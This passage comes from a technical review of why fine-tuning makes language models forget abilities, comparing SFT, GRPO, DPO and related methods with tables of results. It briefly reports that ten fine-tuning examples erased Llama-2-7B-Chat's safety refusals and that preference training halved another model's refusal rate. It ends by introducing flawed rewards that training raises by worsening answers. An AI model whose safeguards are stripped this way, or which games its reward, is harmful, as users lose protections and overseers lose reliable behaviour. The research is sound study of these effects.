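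Padmanabhan and colleagues got less consistent results. They fine-tuned four models on the news stories with and without a penalty, using the same coefficient of 0.1 each time:

| Model | Maths points lost, no penalty | Maths points lost, with penalty | New-facts score, no penalty | New-facts score, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.4 | 1.1 | 44.6 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.4 | 22.3 | 40.9 | 40.1 |
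| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2 | 4.8 | 35.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8 | 9.4 | 35.4 | 30.8 |

The penalty almost eliminated the loss in the smallest model, but that model also learned fewer of the new facts. The penalty made little difference in Qwen2.5-7B, while Qwen3-8B learned less and lost slightly more with it. The same coefficient may also have kept some of these models much closer to their starting points than others.

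Luo and colleagues trained models that handle both images and text on five reasoning tasks, one after another, using GRPO with and without a penalty on the current task. Their 4-billion-parameter model's final average accuracy on the five tasks was 52.2% with the penalty and 48.5% without it. But across three model sizes, the penalty did not consistently improve final accuracy, and it consistently reduced how well the models learned each new task.

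Even when a penalty preserves abilities, we can't conclude that distance caused the loss, because a model trained with a penalty often also learns less of the new task. A cleaner test would compare models that learned the new task equally well from the same kind of training but ended at different distances from the starting model. The oracle test did this in a three-layer network. The closest equivalent in a language model is probably Xie and colleagues' experiment with rewritten refusals, but they didn't measure KL, and the rewriting may have helped in other ways.

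None of these experiments establishes that KL divergence on the training task causes large language models to lose abilities. There is better evidence that it predicts the loss, but that evidence is strongest when the comparison includes both reinforcement learning and SFT, which differ in many ways besides KL divergence.

KL on prompts from the old tasks is more firmly connected to loss of ability, because Pinsker's inequality applies to it directly. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that penalizing KL on earlier data prevented forgetting better than ordinary training on the same data. However, they define forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data, so the penalty acts almost directly on what they set out to reduce. The penalty is therefore a promising remedy, but its success doesn't show that KL on new-task prompts can substitute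 for KL on old ones. Developers who have suitable old prompts can also test the old abilities directly, although measuring KL doesn't require an answer key.

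## Why do some training methods move a model further for the same gain?

Training moves a model furthest when the model has to copy answers it would rarely have given itself. Reinforcement learning usually moves the model less, because it raises the probability of good answers the model already produces. But it still has to move the model a long way if the model almost never answers correctly, and it can cause forgetting when the model learns several tasks in a row.

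### Copying answers and reweighting them

SFT raises the probability of answers in a fixed dataset, however improbable they were before. Policy gradient methods, such as the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO, draw answers from the model during training and raise the probability of those that score well, so they can't reinforce an answer the model never produces.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 25% of the time. It has three correct answers, with probabilities of 0.200, 0.049 and 0.001, and wrong answers share the remaining 0.75. Training could make it fully accurate in several ways:

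| Policy after training | Reverse KL from the start |
|---|---|
| Keeps all its correct answers in their original proportions | ln 4 = 1.39 nats |
| Always gives the most common correct answer | ln 5 = 1.61 nats |
| Always gives the rarest correct answer | ln 1000 = 6.91 nats |

Lee and colleagues' formula for safe answers also applies to correct ones, so a policy that is always right must be at least −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats, from the reference model. The third policy moves 5.52 nats beyond that minimum but is no more accurate. The extra movement comes entirely from favoring a different correct answer from the ones the reference model gave most often.

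SFT on someone else's solutions adds movement of this kind. The model learns the writer's general style more than the exact text, so the extra movement is smaller than you'd expect from the tiny probability of any one long solution. It can still be large, which may be why safety data did less damage when researchers rewrote it in the model's own style.

### The closest correct policy

Shenfeld and colleagues proved a general version of the first row. Their lemma covers any starting distribution over a finite set of answers, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to sum to one gives the policy with the lowest reverse KL from the starting distribution, among all policies that are always right. The lemma requires only that the starting model gives the correct answers some probability.

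Their theorem says that policy gradient training converges to

the policy π that minimizes KL(π || starting policy), among the always-correct policies the model can represent.

The proof breaks training into repeated pairs of steps. The first step finds the always-correct policy closest to the current one, by discarding the current policy's wrong answers. The second fits the model to that policy as closely as the model allows. The theorem needs several assumptions:

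- The set of possible answers is finite, and each answer gets a single reward of 0 or 1.
- The policies the model can represent form an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalizing term. At least one of these policies is always right.
- The second step is exact every time, or its errors add up to a finite total over the whole of training.

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally satisfy the second assumption, so training may not reach the closest policy exactly. The third is also doubtful, because ordinary policy gradient takes one small step towards the filtered policy and then samples again. If the model in the example above has one adjustable score per answer, the first update raises the score of the most common correct answer about four times as much as the score of the next one. Training therefore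 moves from the first row of the table towards the second, which is 1.61 nats from the reference model instead of 1.39. That is still far less than 6.91, so the general tendency can hold even where the theorem doesn't apply.

The assumption about rewards matters more for alignment training. In RLHF, a reward model scores each answer, and one answer usually scores highest. If that is the rarest answer in the example, the policy with the highest expected reward always produces it, and without a KL penalty nothing in the objective favours a policy closer to the reference model. The theorem therefore applies much better to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards than to RLHF.

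### On-policy data and negative examples

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in at least two ways. It trains on answers the model has just produced, and it usually lowers the probability of wrong answers as well as raising that of right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods to find out which difference matters:

| Method | Source of the answers | Learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
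| GRPO | The model, during training | Yes |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model, during training | No |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes |
| SFT | Another model | No |

1–0 Reinforce gives right answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of 0, so it amounts to SFT on correct answers the model has just written. In experiments that trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chemistry questions, 1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO behaved much like SFT. At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained with 1–0 Reinforce or GRPO, which both use the model's own answers, had moved much less in KL and forgotten less.

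This suggests that on-policy data matters more than negative examples, although the evidence comes from only one task and one small model. The SimPO result is harder to interpret because SimPO compares pairs of answers, so its use of wrong answers is not its only difference from SFT. The researchers chose SimPO because a simpler loss that directly lowered the probability of wrong answers was unstable.

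Lai and colleagues (2025) also found that models forget less with reinforcement learning than with SFT, but explained it differently. Shenfeld and colleagues report that Lai's group attributes the difference to negative examples. *Retaining by Doing* reports that the group attributes it to a particular advantage estimator, the rule that turns rewards into a weight for each answer. The two descriptions may overlap, since an estimator can give wrong answers negative weights.

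To test the estimator's role, Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with REINFORCE, an older policy gradient algorithm that they ran without one. Each cell gives the change in accuracy on the trained task, followed by the average change on other tasks, in points:

| Model and training task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
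| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | +24.2 / −5.6 | +5.7 / −2.9 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | +9.4 / −14.6 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | +10.4 / −29.2 | +11.9 / +0.1 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

REINFORCE may cause little forgetting partly because the model learned little. The fairest comparison is Qwen on Countdown, where REINFORCE gained slightly more than SFT and lost nothing on other tasks, while SFT lost 29 points on them. But on IFEval, REINFORCE lost more than GRPO in both models without learning more, so GRPO's estimator may still provide some protection.

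The KL penalty doesn't explain the difference either. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with and without the penalty and found a similar balance of learning and forgetting, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty in their language-model experiments.

The difference also showed up in ordinary conversation. Before training, the Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers. After it learned Countdown, its win rate was 42.0% with GRPO and 0.0% with SFT.

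### Why a model's own answers go stale

In Chen and colleagues' smaller models, SFT on a model's own correct answers often caused as much forgetting as SFT on supplied answers. It ought to have worked well because, by the lemma, a model's own correct answers are a sample from the closest correct policy.

A likely reason is that the dataset is a small, fixed sample. Chen and colleagues generated five answers per problem and kept the correct ones. Even after the model has learned to solve a problem, it can keep reducing its loss by making those answers more probable. In GRPO, by contrast, once every sampled answer to a problem is right, they all get the same reward, so the reward no longer makes any of them more or less probable.

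Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes over the data. When two Qwen models instead generated new answers at the start of each pass, SFT matched or exceeded its accuracy with supplied answers, with little or no forgetting. Chen and colleagues also saved the answers a model produced during GRPO and used them for SFT. The resulting model learned slightly less than the GRPO model and forgot slightly more. Developers may therefore get most of the benefit without the heavy computation of generating new answers at every step.

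### When old behaviour keeps its probability

KL can measure how far a model is from its training target as well as how far it has moved from its starting point. SFT minimizes forward KL, KL(target || policy), where the target is the distribution that produced the training answers. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes reverse KL, KL(policy || target), where the target is the best policy under the penalized objective.

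Forward KL encourages the policy to cover everything in the target, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on one peak, or mode, and drop the rest, which could include old abilities. One might therefore expect reinforcement learning, which corresponds to reverse KL, to cause more forgetting.

Chen and colleagues examined this in a simulation that represented behaviours as bell curves. The target had one peak for old knowledge and a smaller one for the new task, and they measured how much the policy overlapped with each. They trained the policy until its overlap with the new-task peak had risen by 0.9.

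A policy with a single peak had to leave the old behaviour to reach the new one. As expected, it lost slightly more of its overlap with the old peak under reverse KL (0.70) than under forward KL (0.64). When the policy also had a smaller peak that started partway towards the new task, it lost 0.12 of that overlap under forward KL, which shifted probability from the old peak to cover the new behaviour. Reverse KL moved the smaller peak and left the old one largely intact.

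Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like the second case, since it already has many kinds of behaviour. But reverse KL began to cause forgetting when the smaller peak started further from the new task, so reinforcement learning may protect old behaviour only if the model already has something close to the new skill.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analysed the two-peak setting mathematically. Suppose a model reproduces both the old and new behaviours perfectly and gives the old one a share w of its probability. If the two behaviours don't overlap, the forward KL for SFT on new data alone is

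ln( 1 / (1 − w) )

The divergence that training minimises is 1.39 nats when the old behaviour's share, w, is 0.75, 0.69 nats when w is 0.5, and zero only when w is zero. Training therefore keeps reducing w, even though the model had nothing to correct. This is called mass forgetting, and it has been proved to happen even when the old and new behaviours overlap.

They also prove that reverse KL keeps the old behaviour at its intended share if the target includes it. Training can still distort the old behaviour itself, but the pressure to do so falls rapidly as the two behaviours become more distinct. For bell curves separated by δ standard deviations, their bound on this pressure contains the factor exp(−δ²/8), which is about 0.14 at δ = 4 and 0.0003 at δ = 8.

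These two results differ in their targets as well as in the direction of KL, since the reverse KL target contains the old behaviour and the SFT data does not. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that if 10% of the SFT data comes from the old behaviour, forward KL keeps it at a 10% share. Reverse KL towards a target with no old behaviour would also eliminate it. They also analyse TTT-Discover, a recent method that trains on nearly on-policy data, and find that it can abandon the old behaviour if its KL penalty is too weak.

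So this theory can explain why reinforcement learning with a KL penalty retains old behaviour, since the penalty makes the reference model's behaviour part of the target. It doesn't explain why GRPO usually retains about as much without a penalty. The theory also leaves out prompts, so old and new behaviours in it compete directly for probability. In a language model, a maths prompt and a French prompt have separate distributions over answers, and training on one can affect the other only through the weights they share.

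### Transfer from maths training

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, measured performance and KL outside the trained task. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 maths problems, using either GRPO or SFT. For SFT, they used correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, with long reasoning in one dataset and more direct solutions in the other. Outside mathematics, they tested the models on other kinds of reasoning, such as science and coding, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and instruction following.

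| Model | Maths | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning | KL on maths prompts | KL on instruction-following prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT, direct solutions | 32.3 | 44.1 | 29.0 | 0.372 | 0.283 |
| SFT, long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 | not stated | not stated |
| GRPO | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 | 0.084 | 0.019 |

(The averages for other reasoning are recalculated from the individual tests, because the published average of 60.0 for GRPO doesn't match its scores.)

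GRPO gained 26 points in maths, while SFT on direct solutions gained fewer than 5 and moved the model more than four times as far on maths prompts. On instruction-following prompts, which neither method trained on, SFT moved the model about 15 times as far. The SFT model's instruction-following score fell from 69.2 to 41.4, while the GRPO model's rose slightly to 70.0.

Huan and colleagues also asked the SFT model trained on long reasoning to write a resignation email, and it inserted deliberation such as "Hmm" and "Wait". They counted 158 tokens whose ranking had shifted from the base model's, compared with 14 for the GRPO model. Longer answers contain more tokens that can shift, so the counts exaggerate the difference, but the example shows that a style learned on maths can spread to a task where it is unhelpful.

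The experiment doesn't show whether GRPO did better because of its algorithm or because the model trained on its own answers, since both SFT datasets came from another model. Some of the gains outside mathematics may also come from better-formatted answers. The base model scored only 10% on a conversational question-answering test, so GRPO may have taught it to answer in a format the test could score.

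### Limits of reinforcement learning and on-policy data

Most of these experiments trained a model on one new task. Luo and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model on five, one after another: medical questions, navigation, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts. They chose datasets released in 2025, arguing that earlier studies used older datasets that the models might have seen in pretraining, which would make those skills easier to keep.

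The table gives average accuracy on the five tasks, first just after the model learned each one and then at the end. The last column is the average on 11 general tests.

| Method | Just after learning | After all five tasks | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 59.5 |
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | not stated |
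| Dr. GRPO | 55.3 | 44.7 | 51.8 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

SFT lost over 22 points by the end, while the standard reinforcement learning methods lost between 6.5 and 14. After GRPO without a penalty, the model was worse at navigation (15.3%) than before any training (20.8%).

This is consistent with the theorem about the closest correct policy. The theorem covers one task, and each new task starts from the model that the previous task produced, so small moves can add up. The closest correct policy can also be far away. A model that gets a question right 1% of the time has to move at least 4.6 nats to get it right every time, compared with 1.39 nats for a model that starts at 25%.

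After each task, Luo and colleagues' own method, CPO, identifies the weights that moved most and penalizes further changes to them during later tasks. It lost only 2.4 points on the five tasks. Protecting randomly chosen weights instead gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, so the choice of weights mattered. CPO also raised the average score on general tests, but accuracy on questions about real-world photographs fell from 68.2% to 49.4%.

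Training on a model's own answers doesn't guarantee a small move either. *Denser ≠ Better* compares GRPO with self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). In SDPO, the model writes an answer, and a copy of the model that also sees feedback on the task provides target probabilities for it to learn from at every token. GRPO instead gives the whole answer a single reward.

The researchers trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. With a fixed copy, SDPO learned faster than GRPO at first, reaching 56.4% on competition mathematics compared with 44.7%. By the end, its maths score had fallen to 34.4%, close to the 32.7% it had before training. Its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before training. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

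SDPO trained on text the model had written, but the extra information given to the copy could make the copy's targets quite different from what the model would have said. SDPO also repeated any errors or odd habits in those targets at every token. The researchers report that SDPO changed both the weights and the answers more than GRPO did. In another version, the copy absorbed 5% of the trained model's weights at each step, and performance fell to near zero after the third task.

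SDPO hurt performance most on tasks that were moderately similar to the training task. For example, SDPO training on mathematics lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 62.9% to 58.7%, while GRPO training left it at 62.8%. SDPO mostly improved performance on tasks that were very similar to the training task or very different from it.

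## What goes wrong inside the model, and is the ability destroyed or only unused?

Much of the ability that a model seems to lose in fine-tuning is still in its weights, and a few worked examples or a little retraining can often bring it back. But recovery is often incomplete, so some of the ability is probably destroyed.

Three mechanisms could cause a model to lose these abilities. Training on a new task can change weights that old abilities also use. Preference training can make the preferred answers less likely. Training a model to imitate another model can teach it a way of reasoning that it does poorly. The three can occur together, and which matters most probably depends on the training method.

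### Interference in shared weights

A language model uses largely the same weights for every task, so an update that improves one task can harm another. Let θ be the weights, Δ the change that training makes to them, and L the loss on the old task. For a small change,

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the gradient, or slope, of the old loss, and the matrix H describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. If the model had finished learning the old task, the slope is close to zero, which leaves

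increase in old loss ≈ ½ × (length of Δ)² × (curvature in the direction of Δ)

Suppose a model has two weights, and the old loss has a curvature of 100 in the first and 1 in the second. Moving the first weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, while moving the second by 0.1 raises it by only 0.005. The second weight would have to move ten times as far to do the same damage. This is probably one reason that the distance the weights move predicts forgetting poorly.

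KL divergence follows a similar formula for small changes, but its matrix measures how much each direction alters the model's answers to the prompts on which the KL is computed. KL on maths prompts therefore gives most weight to the directions that matter for maths. It should predict the loss of an old ability well only if those directions also matter for that ability, which may be why the results on KL and forgetting are so mixed.

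*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the curvature formula on 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on code. The formula was accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates. At higher rates it predicted more forgetting than occurred, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a forecast.

They also tested whether lower curvature reduces forgetting. Sharpness-aware minimization trains a model towards weights where the loss stays low after a small disturbance. Models pretrained this way had less curvature in the direction that fine-tuning later took. After fine-tuning to the same loss on code, their loss on pretraining text had risen by 0.1, compared with 0.5 after ordinary pretraining. In a 1-billion-parameter model, using the method only late in pretraining reduced the damage from fine-tuning on maths by 31%, but it didn't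 help with fine-tuning on music data.

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead adds a penalty during fine-tuning for changing the directions in which each weight matrix acts most strongly, because these overlap with the directions that most affect the loss. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths with ordinary SFT, it gained 1.28 points in maths and lost 1.42 on other tests. With the penalty, it gained 2.67 and lost only 0.67. These differences are small, but if the penalty had worked only by limiting how much the model changed, it should have reduced the gain in maths too.

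### Changes in the attention heads a model uses

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked for interference in particular parts of a network. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and studied its attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

To find out which heads mattered, they paired chemistry questions with altered versions, such as ones with the answer key swapped. They then ran the model on the original question but replaced some heads' activity with their activity on the altered one. They searched for a circuit, a small set of heads for which this swap made the model give the altered question's answer. They gave each head a value between 0 and 1, where 1 meant it belonged to the circuit. They called a head vulnerable if its value was lower after SFT than after reinforcement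 learning by more than a set margin.

| Model | Heads in its circuit | Share of the original circuit it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 297 | |
| After SFT | about 265 | 52% |
| After reinforcement learning | about 296 | 68% |

The SFT model learned the new task faster, but the reinforcement learning model retained more of its earlier abilities, even though its KL divergence from the original model was larger. Rojas Nunez and colleagues therefore say that output KL alone doesn't fully predict forgetting. They measured KL on prompts from the old tasks, which should predict forgetting better than KL on the new task, so this is a notable exception. But they don't report the KL values or the scores on the old tasks, so it's hard to judge how large the exception is.

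The circuit evidence is also weak. The model has about 576 heads, so a random set of 265 would include 46% of the original circuit on average, and the 52% found after SFT is only slightly higher. The researchers also identified the circuits using chemistry questions, so the overlap doesn't directly show whether the heads behind common sense or instruction following survived.

Reinforcement learning started from the SFT model, not the original one. If SFT dropped some heads and reinforcement learning later brought them back into use, those heads can't have been destroyed. The paper reports that the share of original heads rose from 69.8% to 72.5% between the first and second passes of reinforcement learning. But it also shows both methods starting with the full original circuit, which is hard to reconcile with reinforcement learning having started from the SFT model.

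### Preference training that lowers the preferred answer

DPO trains a model to widen the gap in log-probability between a preferred answer and a rejected one, relative to the reference model. The gap can widen even when both answers become less likely.

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.50 and the rejected one 0.20. After training, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.001. The preferred answer is now 100 times as likely as the rejected one, up from 2.5 times, so the DPO loss has fallen. But the model gives the preferred answer only a fifth as often as before, and nearly 90% of the probability is now on answers outside the pair.

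*Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the logarithms in the loss, which amplify the effect of the rejected answer. For example, doubling the preferred answer's probability adds only 0.69 to the log-probability gap between the two answers, while cutting the rejected answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.001 adds 5.3.

Pal and colleagues (2024) argued that this can hinder learning in mathematics, where changing one token can make a right answer wrong. Suppose the preferred answer is "2+2=4" and the rejected one is "2+2=5". Both begin with "2+2=", so the probability of that opening cancels out of the DPO loss, and the loss does nothing to keep the opening likely. If the same words follow "4" and "5" in a longer solution, DPO trains the model to make those words more likely after "4" and less likely after "5", although the model's internal state is nearly the same in both cases.

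Their remedy, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty from the gap when the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

penalty = λ × max(0, ln(reference probability / current probability))

In the example above, training widened the gap by 3.69 and the penalty is 1.61λ. If λ is more than about 2.3, the loss is higher than if the model hadn't changed. Meng and colleagues say this remedy protects maths performance, and they suggest that the falling probability of preferred answers is one explanation for the drops in GSM8K scores under DPO and SimPO. *Rethinking DPO* argues, however, that DPO-Positive still has the same problem as DPO.

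Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that the preferred answer can lose probability even in a very simple case. They trained models with DPO on a single prompt, with one-token answers. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Probability of preferred answer | Notable tokens that gained |
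|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | A variant of "no", and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "no", and "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "sure", "maybe" and "no" |

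Some of these changes are harmless, such as Llama's fall from 0.99 to 0.03, where the notable gains went to other ways of writing "yes". In the serious cases, the preferred and rejected answers had similar meanings, and an answer with the opposite meaning became more likely.

A model scores each possible next token by comparing a vector for its current internal state with a vector for that token. DPO moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the vectors are (−1, 0) for "No", (−1, −1) for "Never" and (1, 0.5) for "Yes". "No" minus "Never" is (0, 1), because the negative meaning they share cancels out. A step of length 1 in that direction lowers the score of "Never" by 1, leaves "No" unchanged and raises "Yes" by 0.5. "Yes" has therefore gained on "No". (This leaves out changes to the token vectors themselves.)

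For longer answers, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal states over each answer and use the totals to measure how similar the preferred and rejected answers are. Pairs with high similarity contributed most to the fall in the probability of preferred answers. The researchers assume that training can adjust each internal state freely, so their theory leaves out interference between prompts through shared weights.

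The effect can make training do the opposite of what was intended. When Razin and colleagues used preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses were most similar prevented this, and worked better than adding an imitation term to the loss.

These experiments didn't test arithmetic. *ChainPrune* (2026) addresses reasoning more directly, analysing why DPO and SimPO reduce reasoning performance when the preferred answers are short. It points out that the probabilities of preferred and rejected answers often rise or fall together. But this explanation is theoretical, and it can't account for the losses under SFT, which has no rejected answers.

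### An unfamiliar way of reasoning

In experiments published in May 2026, researchers investigated why SFT on another model's answers damages reasoning. They used LoRA to train several models on other models' replies to ordinary chat requests, then gave each model 200 problems from each of four tests.

Scores on MMLU and the instruction-following test IFEval mostly did not fall. Some models did much worse on MATH-500 and a set of Olympiad problems, and the loss on MATH-500 was larger for harder problems. Removing the few simple maths questions from the chat data made no difference. The loss varied greatly with both the model being trained and the one it imitated.

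The researchers tested several explanations:

- **Imitating a weaker model.** Qwen models also lost ability when they learned from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which are stronger than they are.
- **Learning from surprising text.** The text's perplexity under the model correlated only weakly with the loss. Lists of three-digit numbers written by another model had higher perplexity than chat answers but did much less damage.
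- **General damage to the weights.** The researchers trained models on a mixture of two kinds of examples, each with its own label in the prompt. The models did worse on maths only when the test prompt had the label for the other model's style. A model with generally damaged weights should have done worse with either label.

The researchers concluded that the models had learned to reason in an unfamiliar style. Qwen models normally set out mathematical working with headings and typeset formulas, but they stopped doing this after training on answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When the researchers began a trained Qwen model's solution with text from the original model, the trained model's performance recovered quickly. Training Qwen3 models on answers without written-out reasoning did not change the style of their reasoning, and these models also lost less performance when tested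 in their reasoning mode.

The strongest evidence that the ability was unused rather than destroyed came from a small amount of retraining. Before the damaging training, the researchers had saved some of each model's answers to general chat requests. Training the damaged model on a few of these answers usually restored most of its lost maths performance. The answers were unrelated to the maths tests, so they are unlikely to have retaught the model the maths.

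"Style" has to mean more than tone here, because models trained on their own answers written in a pirate's voice lost little or no ability in mathematics. The part of style that matters seems to be how a model breaks down a problem, lays out the steps and checks its work. This may also explain why rewriting safety data in the target model's own words protected reasoning.

### Why long reasoning can suffer first

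A small drop in reliability matters much more in a long solution than in a short answer. If a solution has n steps, each step is right with probability p, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong, the chance of success is pⁿ. This assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them.

| Reliability of each step | 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
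| 97% | 97% | 74% | 22% |

If a model's accuracy at each step fell by two percentage points, its score on a multiple-choice test that needs only one token would hardly change, but its success rate on a 50-step problem would fall by nearly two thirds. This could explain why Qwen2.5-7B lost so much more on GSM8K than on MMLU when Zhu and colleagues strengthened its alignment. If a typical GSM8K problem took five steps, a fall in accuracy per step from about 96% to 92% would be enough to produce the whole 17-point drop.

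Real models sometimes notice and correct their mistakes. Suppose a model gets each step right 97% of the time and catches half its errors. Its effective reliability is then 98.5% per step, and it solves 47% of 50-step problems. If fine-tuning teaches it a style that leaves out checking, its success rate falls to 22%, even though it is no worse at any individual step. A model could therefore lose much of its measured reasoning ability without forgetting any mathematics.

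### Testing whether an ability is still there

One way to test whether an ability is destroyed or only unused is to change the prompt, as Munjal and colleagues did. Worked examples nearly closed the tuned Llama3-70B's gap on GSM8K, so most of that ability was still there. On MedCalc, however, an example widened the gap. A failed prompt doesn't prove that the ability is gone, because another prompt might work.

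Another test is to let the model try many times. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* gives both kinds of score for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after ordinary SFT on maths. The scores for several tries count a problem as solved if any of 4 to 16 attempts is right:

| Test | One try, before | One try, after | Several tries, before | Several tries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 4.79 | 3.96 | 20.00 | 30.00 |
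| AMC23 | 37.03 | 35.00 | 80.00 | 82.50 |
| MATH-500 | 63.35 | 60.95 | 79.20 | 80.60 |
| Minerva | 26.24 | 22.75 | 50.00 | 47.42 |
| Average of all six tests | 26.65 | 25.65 | 48.45 | 51.04 |

On average, the model became slightly less likely to solve a problem on one try but more likely to solve it at least once in several tries. It could still find the solutions, but less reliably. The exception is Minerva, where both scores fell.

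But this test can hide a large loss. A model whose chance of solving a problem falls from 50% to 5% per try will still solve it at least once in 64 tries about 96% of the time. Success within many tries can therefore show that some ability remains, but not that the model is as good as before. In the experiments on reasoning style, allowing up to 64 tries narrowed the gap between a trained Qwen model and the original on Olympiad problems but didn't close it.

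Brief retraining is a more direct test, as long as it can't reteach the ability. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to avoid this problem. They pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

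Zheng and colleagues then retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Even after the full training on new people, its accuracy recovered to 96%. The facts were invented, so the model couldn't have worked out the test answers from the retraining data. It had kept almost all the facts but had stopped using them to answer the questions.

The first 150 steps changed the weights along much the same directions as the original question training, but appeared to undo that training. At this stage, the updates that reduced the new loss increased the old one. So the gradient term in the expansion of the old loss, which the curvature account leaves out, can also matter.

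Zheng and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that undermined its safety training, and its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals raised the score back to about 99%. This is much weaker evidence that the original ability survived than the test with facts about invented people, because a model may be able to learn to refuse from ten examples anyway.

### Hidden and erased knowledge in the same model

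Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that one training run can both hide old knowledge and erase it. In their experiments with invented biographies, recall of the old facts collapsed when the answers about new people came from a different part of the vocabulary than the old answers. Recall then partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, although the model never saw the old ones again. After that, it slowly declined.

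Questions such as "Where is this person from?" produce similar internal states whoever the person is. Training on new facts therefore also moves the states for old facts. If all the new answers lie in one part of the vocabulary, these shifts point in the same direction and add up. The new answers then score higher than the old ones, although the differences between the old facts remain. When the researchers subtracted the shared shift from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline.

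Palit and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. When the new facts were about invented people with randomly chosen attributes, recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered. When the new facts paired real products with their manufacturers, recall of old facts kept falling. The researchers attribute the difference to clues in the product names, such as a car model's name suggesting that the manufacturer is a carmaker. By their account, these clues keep the shared shift useful, so training doesn't reverse it.

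In both cases, removing the single strongest direction from the change to each weight matrix restored much of the lost recall of old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. This is good evidence that the direction of a weight change can matter more than its size. The edit lowered recall of the new facts, but the edited model could recall more old facts than an unedited model with the same accuracy on new ones.

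Recovery was incomplete here too. Removing the shared direction didn't reverse the changes specific to individual facts that built up during training. Some losses also remained in the experiments on reasoning style. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the Qwen models recovered fully after retraining on their own answers, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not. Reinforcement learning on Olympiad problems restored ability only in some cases. These failures don't prove that training destroyed the unrecovered ability, because a longer or better recovery procedure might have restored it.

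## When is a flawed reward the cause of the damage?

A flawed reward is the cause when training raises the reward by making the answers worse. More training on the same reward then usually makes the problem worse, because it reinforces those answers, whereas forgetting is a side effect of learning something else. The two causes can look alike on a benchmark because in both cases the score falls as the model moves away from its reference.

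### Why a learned reward fails further out

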